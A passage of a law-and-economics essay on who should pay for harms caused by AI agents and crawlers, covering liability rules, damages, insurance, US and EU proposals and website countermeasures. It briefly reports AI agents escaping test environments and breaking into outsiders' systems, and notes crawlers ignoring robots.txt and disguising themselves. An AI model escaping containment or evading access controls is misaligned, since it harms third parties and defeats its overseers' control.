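Ayres and Talley (1995), in *Solomonic Bargaining*, make a different argument for liability rules that applies even when the parties can negotiate. They claim that a liability rule with a fixed price, paid whatever the victim's actual loss, can make people reveal more about what they want. If the site can refuse a batch, the owner always gains by exaggerating the harm to get a higher price. But suppose the operator may send the batch whenever it pays 1/2. An owner who claims a harm of 0.9 now seems willing to pay to keep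 the batch away. An owner who would suffer only 0.1 hopes to collect the 1/2 and would accept less to take the batch. Exaggerating is less attractive because an owner who claims a high harm may have to pay.

The earlier model, in which the batch's value *v* and its harm *c* can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1, shows how much this can help. A procedure that completes every worthwhile deal must give an honest operator *v*²/2 and an honest owner (1 − *c*)²/2, plus or minus a fixed amount for each. Before those adjustments, these gains average 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, but the deals create only 1/6. If the site can refuse, neither fixed amount can be negative, so an outsider must supply the missing 1/6. If the operator may send the batch for 1/2, the owner expects (1/2 − *c*)/2 without a deal. This is always at least 1/8 less than (1 − *c*)²/2, so the procedure can take 1/8 from the owner without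 driving the owner away. The subsidy then falls to

1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24

The fixed price therefore removes three quarters of the shortfall, but private information still prevents some deals. Kaplow and Shavell disputed Ayres and Talley's argument on several grounds in a published reply.

Courts sometimes prefer damages because they want to prevent extortion, a reason Krier and Schwab find odd. Suppose pollution does $100,000 in harm and would cost the polluter $1 million to stop. If the court orders the polluter to stop, the neighbour may demand nearly the whole $1 million to waive the order. If the court awards $100,000 in damages instead, the polluter keeps the entire $900,000 gain, which settles who receives it but doesn't make the division fair.

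When many people suffer the harm, the fourth rule requires them to decide together whether to pay, which brings back free riding. Krier and Schwab would instead let the single injurer choose, while the victims pay. In the web example, the operator would receive 3 from the site for giving up the fourth batch, which is worth only 1 to the operator, so it would stop at three. The operator would end with 24 and the site with −12, so the operator would receive all the gain. The 50 owners on a shared server would not have to reach an agreement, but someone would still have to make them pay.

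Liability rules work best for harm that server logs can measure. Logs are much less useful for measuring a loss of privacy, or damage to an archive that matters mainly to the person who made it.

### When a breach must cost more than the harm

Kaplow and Shavell try to explain why the law usually protects possessions with property rules but uses liability rules for harmful externalities. Calabresi and Melamed explain the difference by asking why a thief should pay more than the value of what was stolen. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone who might be in an accident, but a thief knows what to take and from whom, and could have made an offer. If thieves only had to pay the assessed value, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing, so criminal law adds a penalty on top of that value.

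A site's right to refuse agents needs similar support. Suppose an operator ignores the refusal and sends one batch worth 10 to it. If it pays only for the harm, which is 3, it still gains 7, and the refusal has become a price. The penalty must exceed 10 to make the batch a loss, or 40 if the site catches only one such agent in four. An operator that slows a site by accident hasn't evaded a negotiation, so it makes more sense to charge it only for the harm.

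### Why the starting right matters

Even if two parties can bargain, the outcome may depend on which of them holds the right. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a right to make noise makes noisy people richer, and people's wealth affects how much noise or silence they will buy. A hobbyist who suffers harm of 3 from the fourth batch might accept 3 to allow it but be able to afford only 0.8 to stop it. The operator, who gains 1 from the batch, will neither pay 3 to send it nor give it up for 0.8. It therefore sends four batches if it holds the right and no more than three if the hobbyist does. As Krier and Schwab observe, a court cannot then give the right to whoever values it most, because who values it most depends on who already has it.

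The endowment effect can create this gap even when money is not short. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half the students in a group and let them all trade. Since chance decided who received a mug, about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because owners typically asked for about twice what the others would pay. When students traded tokens with a fixed cash value, the expected number changed hands. A company that values its server only for the income is closer to the students with tokens. A hobbyist may be closer to the students with mugs, and an agent that represents the hobbyist faithfully would bargain the same way.

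Farnsworth (1999), in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, asked lawyers about 20 disputes between neighbours that courts had decided. The parties had not negotiated after judgment in any of them. The lawyers blamed hostility between the neighbours and a reluctance to treat the rights as something to sell, and most didn't think the parties would have bargained if the other side had won. The sample is small, and neighbours who get along rarely sue each other all the way to judgment. But these were the people for whom a court's choice between the two sides mattered most, and they did not trade afterward as the Coase theorem predicts. Hostility may not affect software agents, but their owners can still instruct them not to sell their rights.

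When too many people are involved to negotiate, the initial assignment of rights can last for centuries. Galiani cites the Mesta, a guild of migratory shepherds in Spain that received rights of passage and pasture from the Crown. Millions of farmers and herders could not negotiate with one another, so the grant determined how people used the land. Galiani expects AI to make contracts cheaper to write and monitor, but notes that this doesn't settle who owns the rights.

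Bargaining also requires the parties to agree on who holds the right. In their review of environmental disputes, Deryugina and colleagues find that many cases that looked suitable for a deal ended up in court, often because the parties disagreed about whether the polluter had a right to pollute. If an operator believes that public pages are open to everyone and an owner believes that agents need permission, each will expect the other to pay, and faster negotiation won't resolve that disagreement.

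### Harms that nobody may sell

Some deals harm people outside them. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, which would harm many neighbours. The state could make the buyer pay for the harm. But if the total is certain to exceed anything the buyer would pay, forbidding the sale takes less work than adding up the losses. Suppose an agent's errand would expose private records of 10,000 people, each of whom would lose at least 5, and the errand cannot be worth more than 1,000. The total loss would be at least 50,000, so the errand should not go ahead, and there is no need to calculate the exact figure.

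Calabresi and Melamed also consider banning some transactions because they cause losses that no outsider can value acceptably in money, such as the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery. People sometimes also want a ban to protect themselves by limiting their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A site owner might forbid its own agent to pay anyone for holding back traffic. An extortionist who knows about the ban has nothing to gain from a threat.

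The argument for inalienability is strongest when harm is catastrophic or irreversible. Calabresi and Melamed mention future generations who may inherit an environment they are "powerless to reverse". A property rule does not protect people who cannot yet refuse a deal. A liability rule requires somebody to assess damages, which may exceed what any operator could pay. If most people died, few would be left to receive compensation. Krier's plan for large-scale bargaining also relies on outright prohibition for some dangers.

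The equivalent of an inalienability rule in an agent's design is a constraint that no reward can outweigh and no operator can waive. An impact penalty is not such a constraint, because a large enough task reward outweighs it, however high the penalty is set. Designers must still define the act, and the constraint will forbid it even when it would do more good than harm.

Bans can also serve people other than those they are supposed to protect. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose residents may not sell their right to clean water to a chemical factory. The rule might protect the residents' long-term interests, or it might preserve a resort for the rich while the residents lose their jobs. A platform that bans outside agents, citing its users' safety, may likewise be keeping out competitors. One way to check is to ask who would gain if users could consent for themselves.

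Calabresi and Melamed thought a complete ban on pollution was unrealistic, but that inalienability could be used to limit how much is allowed. For example, if a website shares a server with an emergency service, the website's owner could be free to sell access up to the point where the emergency service would slow down, but have no right to sell more.

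## Paying damages after the harm

Most side effects are not serious enough to ban, but many fall on strangers who had no chance to negotiate. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems, according to a December Reuters report on the European Commission's plans to investigate both companies. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests, so the companies could not have agreed a price with them beforehand. There appears to be no public record of either company compensating them.

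A liability rule can compensate outsiders for harm and also prevent it, because people who expect to pay damages take more care. If a test has a 1% chance of letting an agent escape and do $1 million of damage to outsiders, a developer that would have to pay for that damage has reason to spend up to $10,000 on removing the risk.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less than *due care*, the level of care that courts require. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that negligence is the usual rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

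For example, an agent might crash a stranger's server while doing a task, causing harm of 100. Its operator can run it without checks, pay 2 for basic checks or pay 5 for thorough ones.

| Spent on checks | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Checks plus harm | Operator's cost, strict liability | Operator's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
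| 5 | 3% | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If *x* is the spending on care, *r*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *H* the harm, the best level of care minimizes

*x* + *r*(*x*) · *H*

Here that means basic checks. Under strict liability the operator pays for both its precautions and the harm, so it also chooses basic checks. Under negligence, if the court sets due care at 2, an operator that spends 2 escapes liability and has no reason to spend more.

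A court that applies strict liability only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the operator took. Mistakes in these judgments can lead operators to take too much care. If courts wrongly found basic checks inadequate in 70% of cases, an operator that used basic checks would expect to lose 2 + 0.7 · 5 = 5.5, so it would buy the thorough checks for 5 instead.

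Strict liability and negligence also differ in how often they lead operators to run the agent. If the errand is worth 4, the agent shouldn't run it, because care and expected harm total 7 even with basic checks. Under strict liability, the operator would lose 3 by running it. Under negligence, the operator gains 2 and leaves the stranger with an expected loss of 5. Shavell traces this to the negligence standard, which covers how carefully people act but usually not how often. This omission matters more for software, since an operator can repeat a careful errand a million times at little cost.

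### Harm that is hard to trace

Damages deter less when the injurer may never be found. Suppose a site can trace only one batch in four to its operator. If damages equal the harm of 3, the operator expects to pay 0.75 per batch, so it sends the fourth batch, which is worth 1. If *p* is the chance of tracing the harm, expected damages equal the harm only when a court awards

*H*/*p*

If *p* is 1/4, damages are 12 for each batch the site can trace. The operator again expects to pay 3 per batch, so it stops at three batches.

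The multiplier has to match the operator's chance of being caught. An operator that openly identifies its agent would pay 12 for every batch, which is more than even the first batch is worth, so it would send none and the joint gain would fall from 12 to zero. A fixed multiplier also rewards concealment, because an operator that cut its chance of being caught from 1/4 to 1/16 would again expect to pay only 0.75 per batch. Courts could avoid both problems by charging operators who identify themselves or report an accident only for the harm, and charging those who hide the higher sum. Developers disclosed the 2026 break-ins themselves, but the next developer may keep quiet if disclosure brings a larger bill than silence.

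Some harms have no single culprit, even when every log is complete. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, cites experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without their owners agreeing to it. Nobody chose the overall pattern of high prices, although an operator authorised each sale. Courts normally hold a party liable only for losses it caused. Shavell explains that dropping this requirement under strict liability could make useful activities unprofitable, since a firm might have to pay for harm that would have happened anyway.

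### Operators who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studied injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability from an accident the same as a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose the operator in the server example has assets of 30 and, for now, that care takes effort rather than money. Under strict liability, running without checks costs the operator 10% of 30, or 3. Basic checks cost 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so it skips them. Under negligence it still chooses basic checks, because they cost 2 and eliminate an expected payment of 3. Strict liability produces basic checks only if the operator has more than 40, while negligence needs only a little over 20. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. But in this example, negligence still produces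 more care from an operator with 30, even if the checks cost cash.

Poor operators also run too many errands. Under strict liability, an operator with assets of 30 would run an errand worth 4 without checks and expect to keep 1, although the errand does 10 in expected harm. Raising damages to make up for poor tracing doesn't deter operators who can't pay the higher award. If victims can trace one crash in four, the right award for a harm of 100 is 400, but an operator with assets of 100 loses the same amount whether the award is 100 or 400. Some operators will limit their assets on purpose, for example by setting up a subsidiary that owns almost nothing to run their riskiest agents.

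One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. With assets of 50, the operator would expect to lose 5 without checks and 4.5 with basic ones, so it would run the basic checks. But the requirement would also exclude an operator with assets of 30 whose errand is worth 9, even if it would take care and so create a joint gain of 2.

*Compulsory insurance* lets people with few assets take part. They rarely buy full cover voluntarily, since the person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that a duty to insure leads people to take more care if insurers can observe their level of care, and less if insurers can't. In the server example, an insurer that can see the checks charges a premium of 10, 5 or 3, and the operator chooses basic checks. If the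 premium is the same regardless of the checks, the operator saves 2 by running none.

Insurers may be able to observe an agent better than they can a driver. They can ask for its logs, permissions and test results. Past claims are a weaker guide, because an operator may replace the model several times a year.

Another response is to hold someone else liable, such as a party that has some control over the injurer and can afford to pay. For agents, that is often the developer. Developer liability works less well when users download a model and change it, because the developer may then have little control over what the agent does.

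### Victims who have no reason to take care

As before, a site owner who receives full compensation has no reason to spend 4 on the cache, so the joint gain stays at 12 instead of rising to 18.

Courts can restore the owner's incentive through a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which victims who failed to take reasonable care recover nothing. If a court counts the cache as reasonable care, an owner without one bears the full harm of 12 from the four batches. The owner therefore buys the cache, so the batches harm nobody and the joint gain is 18. The operator ends with 22 and the owner with −4. A court that thought this unfair could make the operator refund the price of the cache, which would leave the operator with 18 and the owner with zero.

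An ordinary negligence rule can have the same effect. If an operator that stops at three batches has taken due care, the owner bears the harm of 9 and would rather spend 4 on the cache. The fourth batch then causes no harm, so the operator can send it without owing anything.

The defence works only if courts know which precautions are worth their cost. A cache costing 11 would not be worth it, because the joint gain would be 22 − 11 = 11, compared with 12 for three batches and no cache. If a court required the cache anyway, the owner would still install it, paying 11 to avoid a loss of 12. Courts would have to make this judgement for sites of very different sizes, and a hobbyist may be unable to afford a precaution that is cheap for a retailer.

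Shavell shows that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity, even with the right standards of care. The operator runs the right number of errands only if it bears the full loss, but then the owner has no reason to consider that loss when deciding how many pages to host on a fragile server.

### Damages or rules set in advance

A regulator could instead require basic checks before any agent runs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

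For everyday errands, the operator's knowledge is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. The operator knows what its errand is worth and can adapt its precautions, while a regulator would have to write one rule for millions of different tasks. This reason is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. A small business that rents a model is unlikely to discover that the model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, but an agency that receives incident reports from every developer might.

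Whether an operator can pay damages depends on its resources and the size of the harm. A large developer can compensate a company for a break-in, but a hobbyist may not be able to, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Rules set in advance are therefore more useful for operators with little money and for the worst risks.

Many victims will never sue. They may not know whose agent slowed their server, or the loss may be too small to justify a claim. Shavell describes a harm that will happen unless the injurer spends one hundredth of the harm's value on prevention. If a lawsuit costs more than the harm, nobody sues, so the injurer spends nothing on prevention. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, help when one agent has harmed thousands of people in the same way.

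Either liability or inspection can cost less to run. Liability costs nothing to administer when nothing goes wrong, while inspectors have to check harmless agents along with dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspecting a small number of advanced models before release might cost less than suing over the harm they do, but inspecting every errand an agent runs would not be worth the cost.

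Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators lack full information and injurers may avoid paying in full. A required check can guard against careless operators with few assets, and liability can encourage better-funded operators to do more than the check requires when their own errands are riskier.

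Safety standards can replace some liability instead of adding to it. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that unpredictable courts discourage useful new activity. In their model, firms that meet a safety standard should sometimes be exempt from lawsuits and at other times face smaller penalties. For AI agents, this approach is only as good as the standard. Under a full exemption, a developer that had passed every required test would owe nothing if its agent escaped in a way the tests missed.

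### Catastrophes and agents without intentions

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses harms so large that no court could collect the damages and no insurer could cover them. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a type of failure does $10 million of harm, and we should expect one $100 billion catastrophe for every 1,000 such failures. Each small failure then represents $100 million of expected harm for which nobody could collect damages later. A court would award that sum on top of the $10 million, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still could. An agent breaking into another company's systems during a test might be one such failure.

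The estimate of one in 1,000 is hard to justify because courts have no record of such catastrophes. If the right figure were one in 10,000, the extra award should be $10 million, and if it were one in 100, $1 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's plan would have to change that practice. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the extra award in the example is already at that limit. The plan would also do nothing about a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first.

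Weil would also apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development and require developers to carry insurance. Insurance would spread moderate losses, but insurers can go bankrupt too, so the extra damages and direct limits on the risk would still be needed.

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), addresses another gap. Many legal rules depend on what somebody meant to do, so if courts treat software as having no intentions, a company might escape responsibility by replacing an employee with an agent. Ayres and Balkin would judge the agent's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. A developer could not then defend itself by showing that nobody intended a break-in.

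A human standard may be too low for software. Suppose the agent and a reasonable employee would each crash the server 5% of the time, and the developer could reduce the agent's rate to 1% for an extra 1. That would prevent 4 in expected harm, but the developer would not have to do it because the agent is already as careful as the employee. Courts could instead compare the agent with other agents, but they would then need to know what current models can achieve.

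### American proposals

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue. One obstacle is intent, because the main federal computer-crime statute, which also lets some victims sue, applies to people who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorisation. Victims can still bring negligence claims under state law, but they would have to show what the developer should have done differently.

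Several proposals would make it easier to recover damages. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack somebody, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would help third parties sue developers.

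The SAFE AI Act is broader, but it is not law. Three members of the House released an outline of it in November 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover the owners of the systems that agents broke into, and they would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they could deter a developer without compensating its victims.

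The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model state bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Its alternative bill would treat such an AI model as a product and let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers *jointly and severally* liable. A victim could then collect the full sum from whichever of them has money, and the companies could divide the cost according to their part in the harm.

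Both bills would ban contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other companies. By Coase's reasoning, this ban may have a drawback, since businesses might use such contracts to place the risk with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The ban makes more sense when the other company couldn't pay. Without the ban, a developer facing 100 in damages could transfer the liability to a customer with assets of 10, and neither would have enough reason to prevent the harm.

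Some lawmakers would reduce liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained their models and what the models are supposed to do (VentureBeat, 2025). Disclosure may help customers choose a safer model, but it does little to protect a third party harmed by an agent that someone else chose and instructed.

### Product liability in the European Union

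The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Even a manufacturer that was not negligent must compensate people harmed by its defective product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so the argument about the cache could still be made.

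The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A hobbyist might have a claim if an agent destroyed their photo archive, but a shop owner who lost sales because agents slowed the shop's website would not.

The companies affected by the 2026 break-ins could not use the directive either, because only individuals can claim under it. A developer also has a defence if its model has not reached the market, which is probably the case while the model is still being tested. Companies must instead rely on national law, where they will often have to prove fault. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents, including for harm that agents do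 before they go on sale.

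## How websites and other services handle AI traffic

Website owners block AI traffic, charge for it, sell licences, sue and set quotas, without waiting for the law to decide who should pay for its side effects. Many do several of these at once. Some of the traffic comes from *crawlers*, programs that copy pages in bulk to train AI models or help them answer questions, and some comes from agents that visit a site for one user.

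### What the traffic costs

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that downloads of images and other media used 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024 (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). It attributed the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

A bot's visit also tends to cost Wikimedia more than a reader's. People mostly read popular pages, which regional centres can serve from stored copies. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, and those requests go to a main data centre. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots make 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both shares count the same kind of request, a bot's request is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. A cache removed all the harm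 in the web example, but Wikimedia's caches help much less with crawlers that try to fetch every page.

In *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, described a crawler with a bug that made it download the same files over and over. The crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, which cost Read the Docs more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Read the Docs blocked the crawler and began discussing a refund with the company responsible, which it could do only because it knew whose crawler it was.

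AI systems may also reduce the number of people who visit websites. Human page views on Wikipedia were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports, citing the analytics firm Similarweb, that some major news sites lost over 30% of their traffic. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other changes in people's habits. Counts of human readers also depend on detecting bots. For example, a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from bots.

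A lost visit is a different kind of harm from a slow server. If a reader gets the same answer faster elsewhere, the reader gains at the site's expense, much as when a shop loses a customer to a rival. Other people lose too if sites stop publishing the material that AI systems copy, or if Wikipedia can no longer recruit enough volunteers and donors from among its readers. A charge equal to the cost of serving each page would not cover any of these losses.

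### Asking crawlers to keep out

A site owner can refuse crawlers in a file called *robots.txt*, which lists the pages that each crawler may fetch. Writing the file takes little effort, but compliance is voluntary. The internet standard for these files, RFC 9309 (2022), states that they are not a form of access authorization. An owner who relies on one has therefore declared a property rule but cannot enforce it.

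Many crawlers obey robots.txt, but TollBit, which sells a payment system for AI traffic, reported in *State of the Bots* that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored it in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has an interest in a high figure, but university researchers also found that bots often disregard the file. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of their own institution's websites and found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

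Websites can instead block crawlers with software. When Read the Docs blocked every bot that its network provider had identified as an AI crawler, traffic from file downloads fell by 75%, from about 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. Read the Docs estimated the saving at up to $1,500 a month.

However, a site can only block a crawler it recognizes. Sites usually rely on the *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the program but that its operator can set to anything. *Computing* reports that bots increasingly imitate human visitors to avoid detection. Blocking by name therefore stops crawlers that are accurately labeled and gives operators a reason to mislabel theirs, just as a fixed multiplier on damages falls hardest on operators who identify themselves.

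Some sites instead make every visitor's computer do some work before a page loads. A free program called Anubis gives the browser a small puzzle, which takes little computing for one reader but a lot for a crawler that requests a million pages. Venerandi (2025), in *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, reports a test by GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux. In two and a half hours, its server received about 81,000 requests, and only 3% of them came with a solved puzzle. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up. The puzzle works like a tax that raises no revenue, since the visitor uses electricity and the site receives nothing. By August 2025, the code-hosting service Codeberg was reporting that some crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

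### Posted prices

A site can charge crawlers for access instead of blocking them. The network company Cloudflare introduced a system for this, *pay per crawl*, in July 2025. The site's owner decides whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it, and sets one price per request for the whole site. When a crawler that has to pay requests a page, it receives the message "402 Payment Required" and the price. It can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers have to register and sign their requests cryptographically, so a site can identify who owes each payment.

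This removes most of the work of negotiating, so it suits a small site. But the price may not match the harm. A single price for every page is too high for a popular page served from a cache and too low for an obscure one. The most profitable price will also usually be above the harm and keep out some worthwhile visits, as it does when the owner sets the price of a batch.

*Really Simple Licensing*, a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a site's robots.txt file point to licence terms that software can read. The terms may include a fee for each time a crawler fetches a page, or for each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. An associated collective offers to negotiate for many sites together, as music-rights societies do for songwriters. This could solve the problem of needing 50 owners to sign separately, but only with AI companies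 that want a licence. Crawlers that ignore robots.txt will ignore the terms too, so the site still needs a way to block them.

There is little public evidence on how much money posted prices bring in or how many crawlers pay rather than go elsewhere.

### Licences and lawsuits

Large publishers negotiate their own terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Amazon to Pay New York Times at Least $20 Million a Year in AI Deal* (2025) that the price could reach $25 million a year. A year earlier, it reported that OpenAI's licence with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, was worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals mostly cover the use of articles, and server load is a minor concern.

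Wikimedia's deals are closer to payment for traffic. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free under its licence, so the foundation has little to sell except fast and reliable access. Mueller and colleagues summarized the position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that now pay for access. *Mining the commons* accepts that this can look like overdue cost recovery but argues that it comes uncomfortably close to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of shared land for private gain. On that view, the deals leave out the volunteers who wrote the articles. The objection has some merit, though the volunteers also lose if crawlers slow the site and nobody pays for more servers.

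A publisher's bargaining power depends partly on what it could win in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, before it licensed its articles to Amazon. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, however small the owner's loss, so the plaintiffs had a strong threat. But owners can usually claim such awards only if they registered the work before it was copied, and few small websites register their pages.

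Copyright suits don't set a price for ordinary crawling either, and a site that loses one still has to pay for the server load crawlers create. In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use on the facts before them, although one added that such copying will often be illegal.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The clearest dispute over who holds the right concerns an agent that shops for one person. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can find and buy goods. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. The assistant entered anyway, without the identification in its user-agent string that would have let Amazon block it. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer sent a letter, Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, that accused Perplexity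 of refusing to operate transparently.

Both companies believed the law was already on their side. Amazon's complaint, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, refers to Amazon's "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. Amazon's customers may log in to their own accounts, so the question was whether they could have software do it for them. Perplexity also argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

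Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute, and a similar California law. To sue under the federal act, a company must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon cited the hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Perplexity's Comet agent. Amazon incurred this cost by enforcing its refusal to admit the agent, and would have incurred it even if the agent's visits did no other harm. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

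In Smith (2026), *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime. They also found the evidence of harm weak, because Amazon's claim that an agent might make shopping worse was abstract and Perplexity said it had fixed the security risks.

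On 10 September the court refused another request from Amazon, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law. The new version also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

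The ruling does not give agents a right to enter any store. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether the answer would change if Perplexity controlled it more closely. According to the opinion, Amazon can also still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. Judge Chesney's order had given Amazon a court-enforced property rule. Amazon may still refuse agents, but for now it has to rely on its own software and contracts to keep them out. The most obvious defendant for a breach of those contracts is a customer, and a retailer is unlikely to want to sue its customers.

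Blocking an agent can be enough to start a negotiation with its developer. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to remove its store from the agent, so Amazon blocked Muse. Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see people's passwords. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two companies were discussing a deal to end the block by late November.

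The talks are much more about search results and advertising than server load. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent may skip the ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Meta has something to offer in return, since more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October and shopping is its most common use.

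Two identifiable companies that have a lot to gain and can enforce an agreement are good candidates for a Coasean bargain, but they may still fail to reach one. A bargain could also create a new side effect. If Meta agreed that Muse would give weight to Amazon's advertisements, Muse's users, who aren't part of the negotiations, might get worse recommendations.

### Flat limits

Some services give every user the same quota. In March 2026, Wikimedia announced limits on how many requests a program may make through its *APIs*, the channels it provides for software. Tweed (2026) explained in *Add support for new global API limits* that automated requests had put an unsustainable load on Wikimedia's infrastructure since 2024. Such limits protect the servers without anyone working out what a request is worth, but a service can enforce them only on users it can tell apart. According to Wikimedia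 Foundation slides, some bots ignore both rate limits and robots.txt.

Moderators have limited time to check the papers submitted to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

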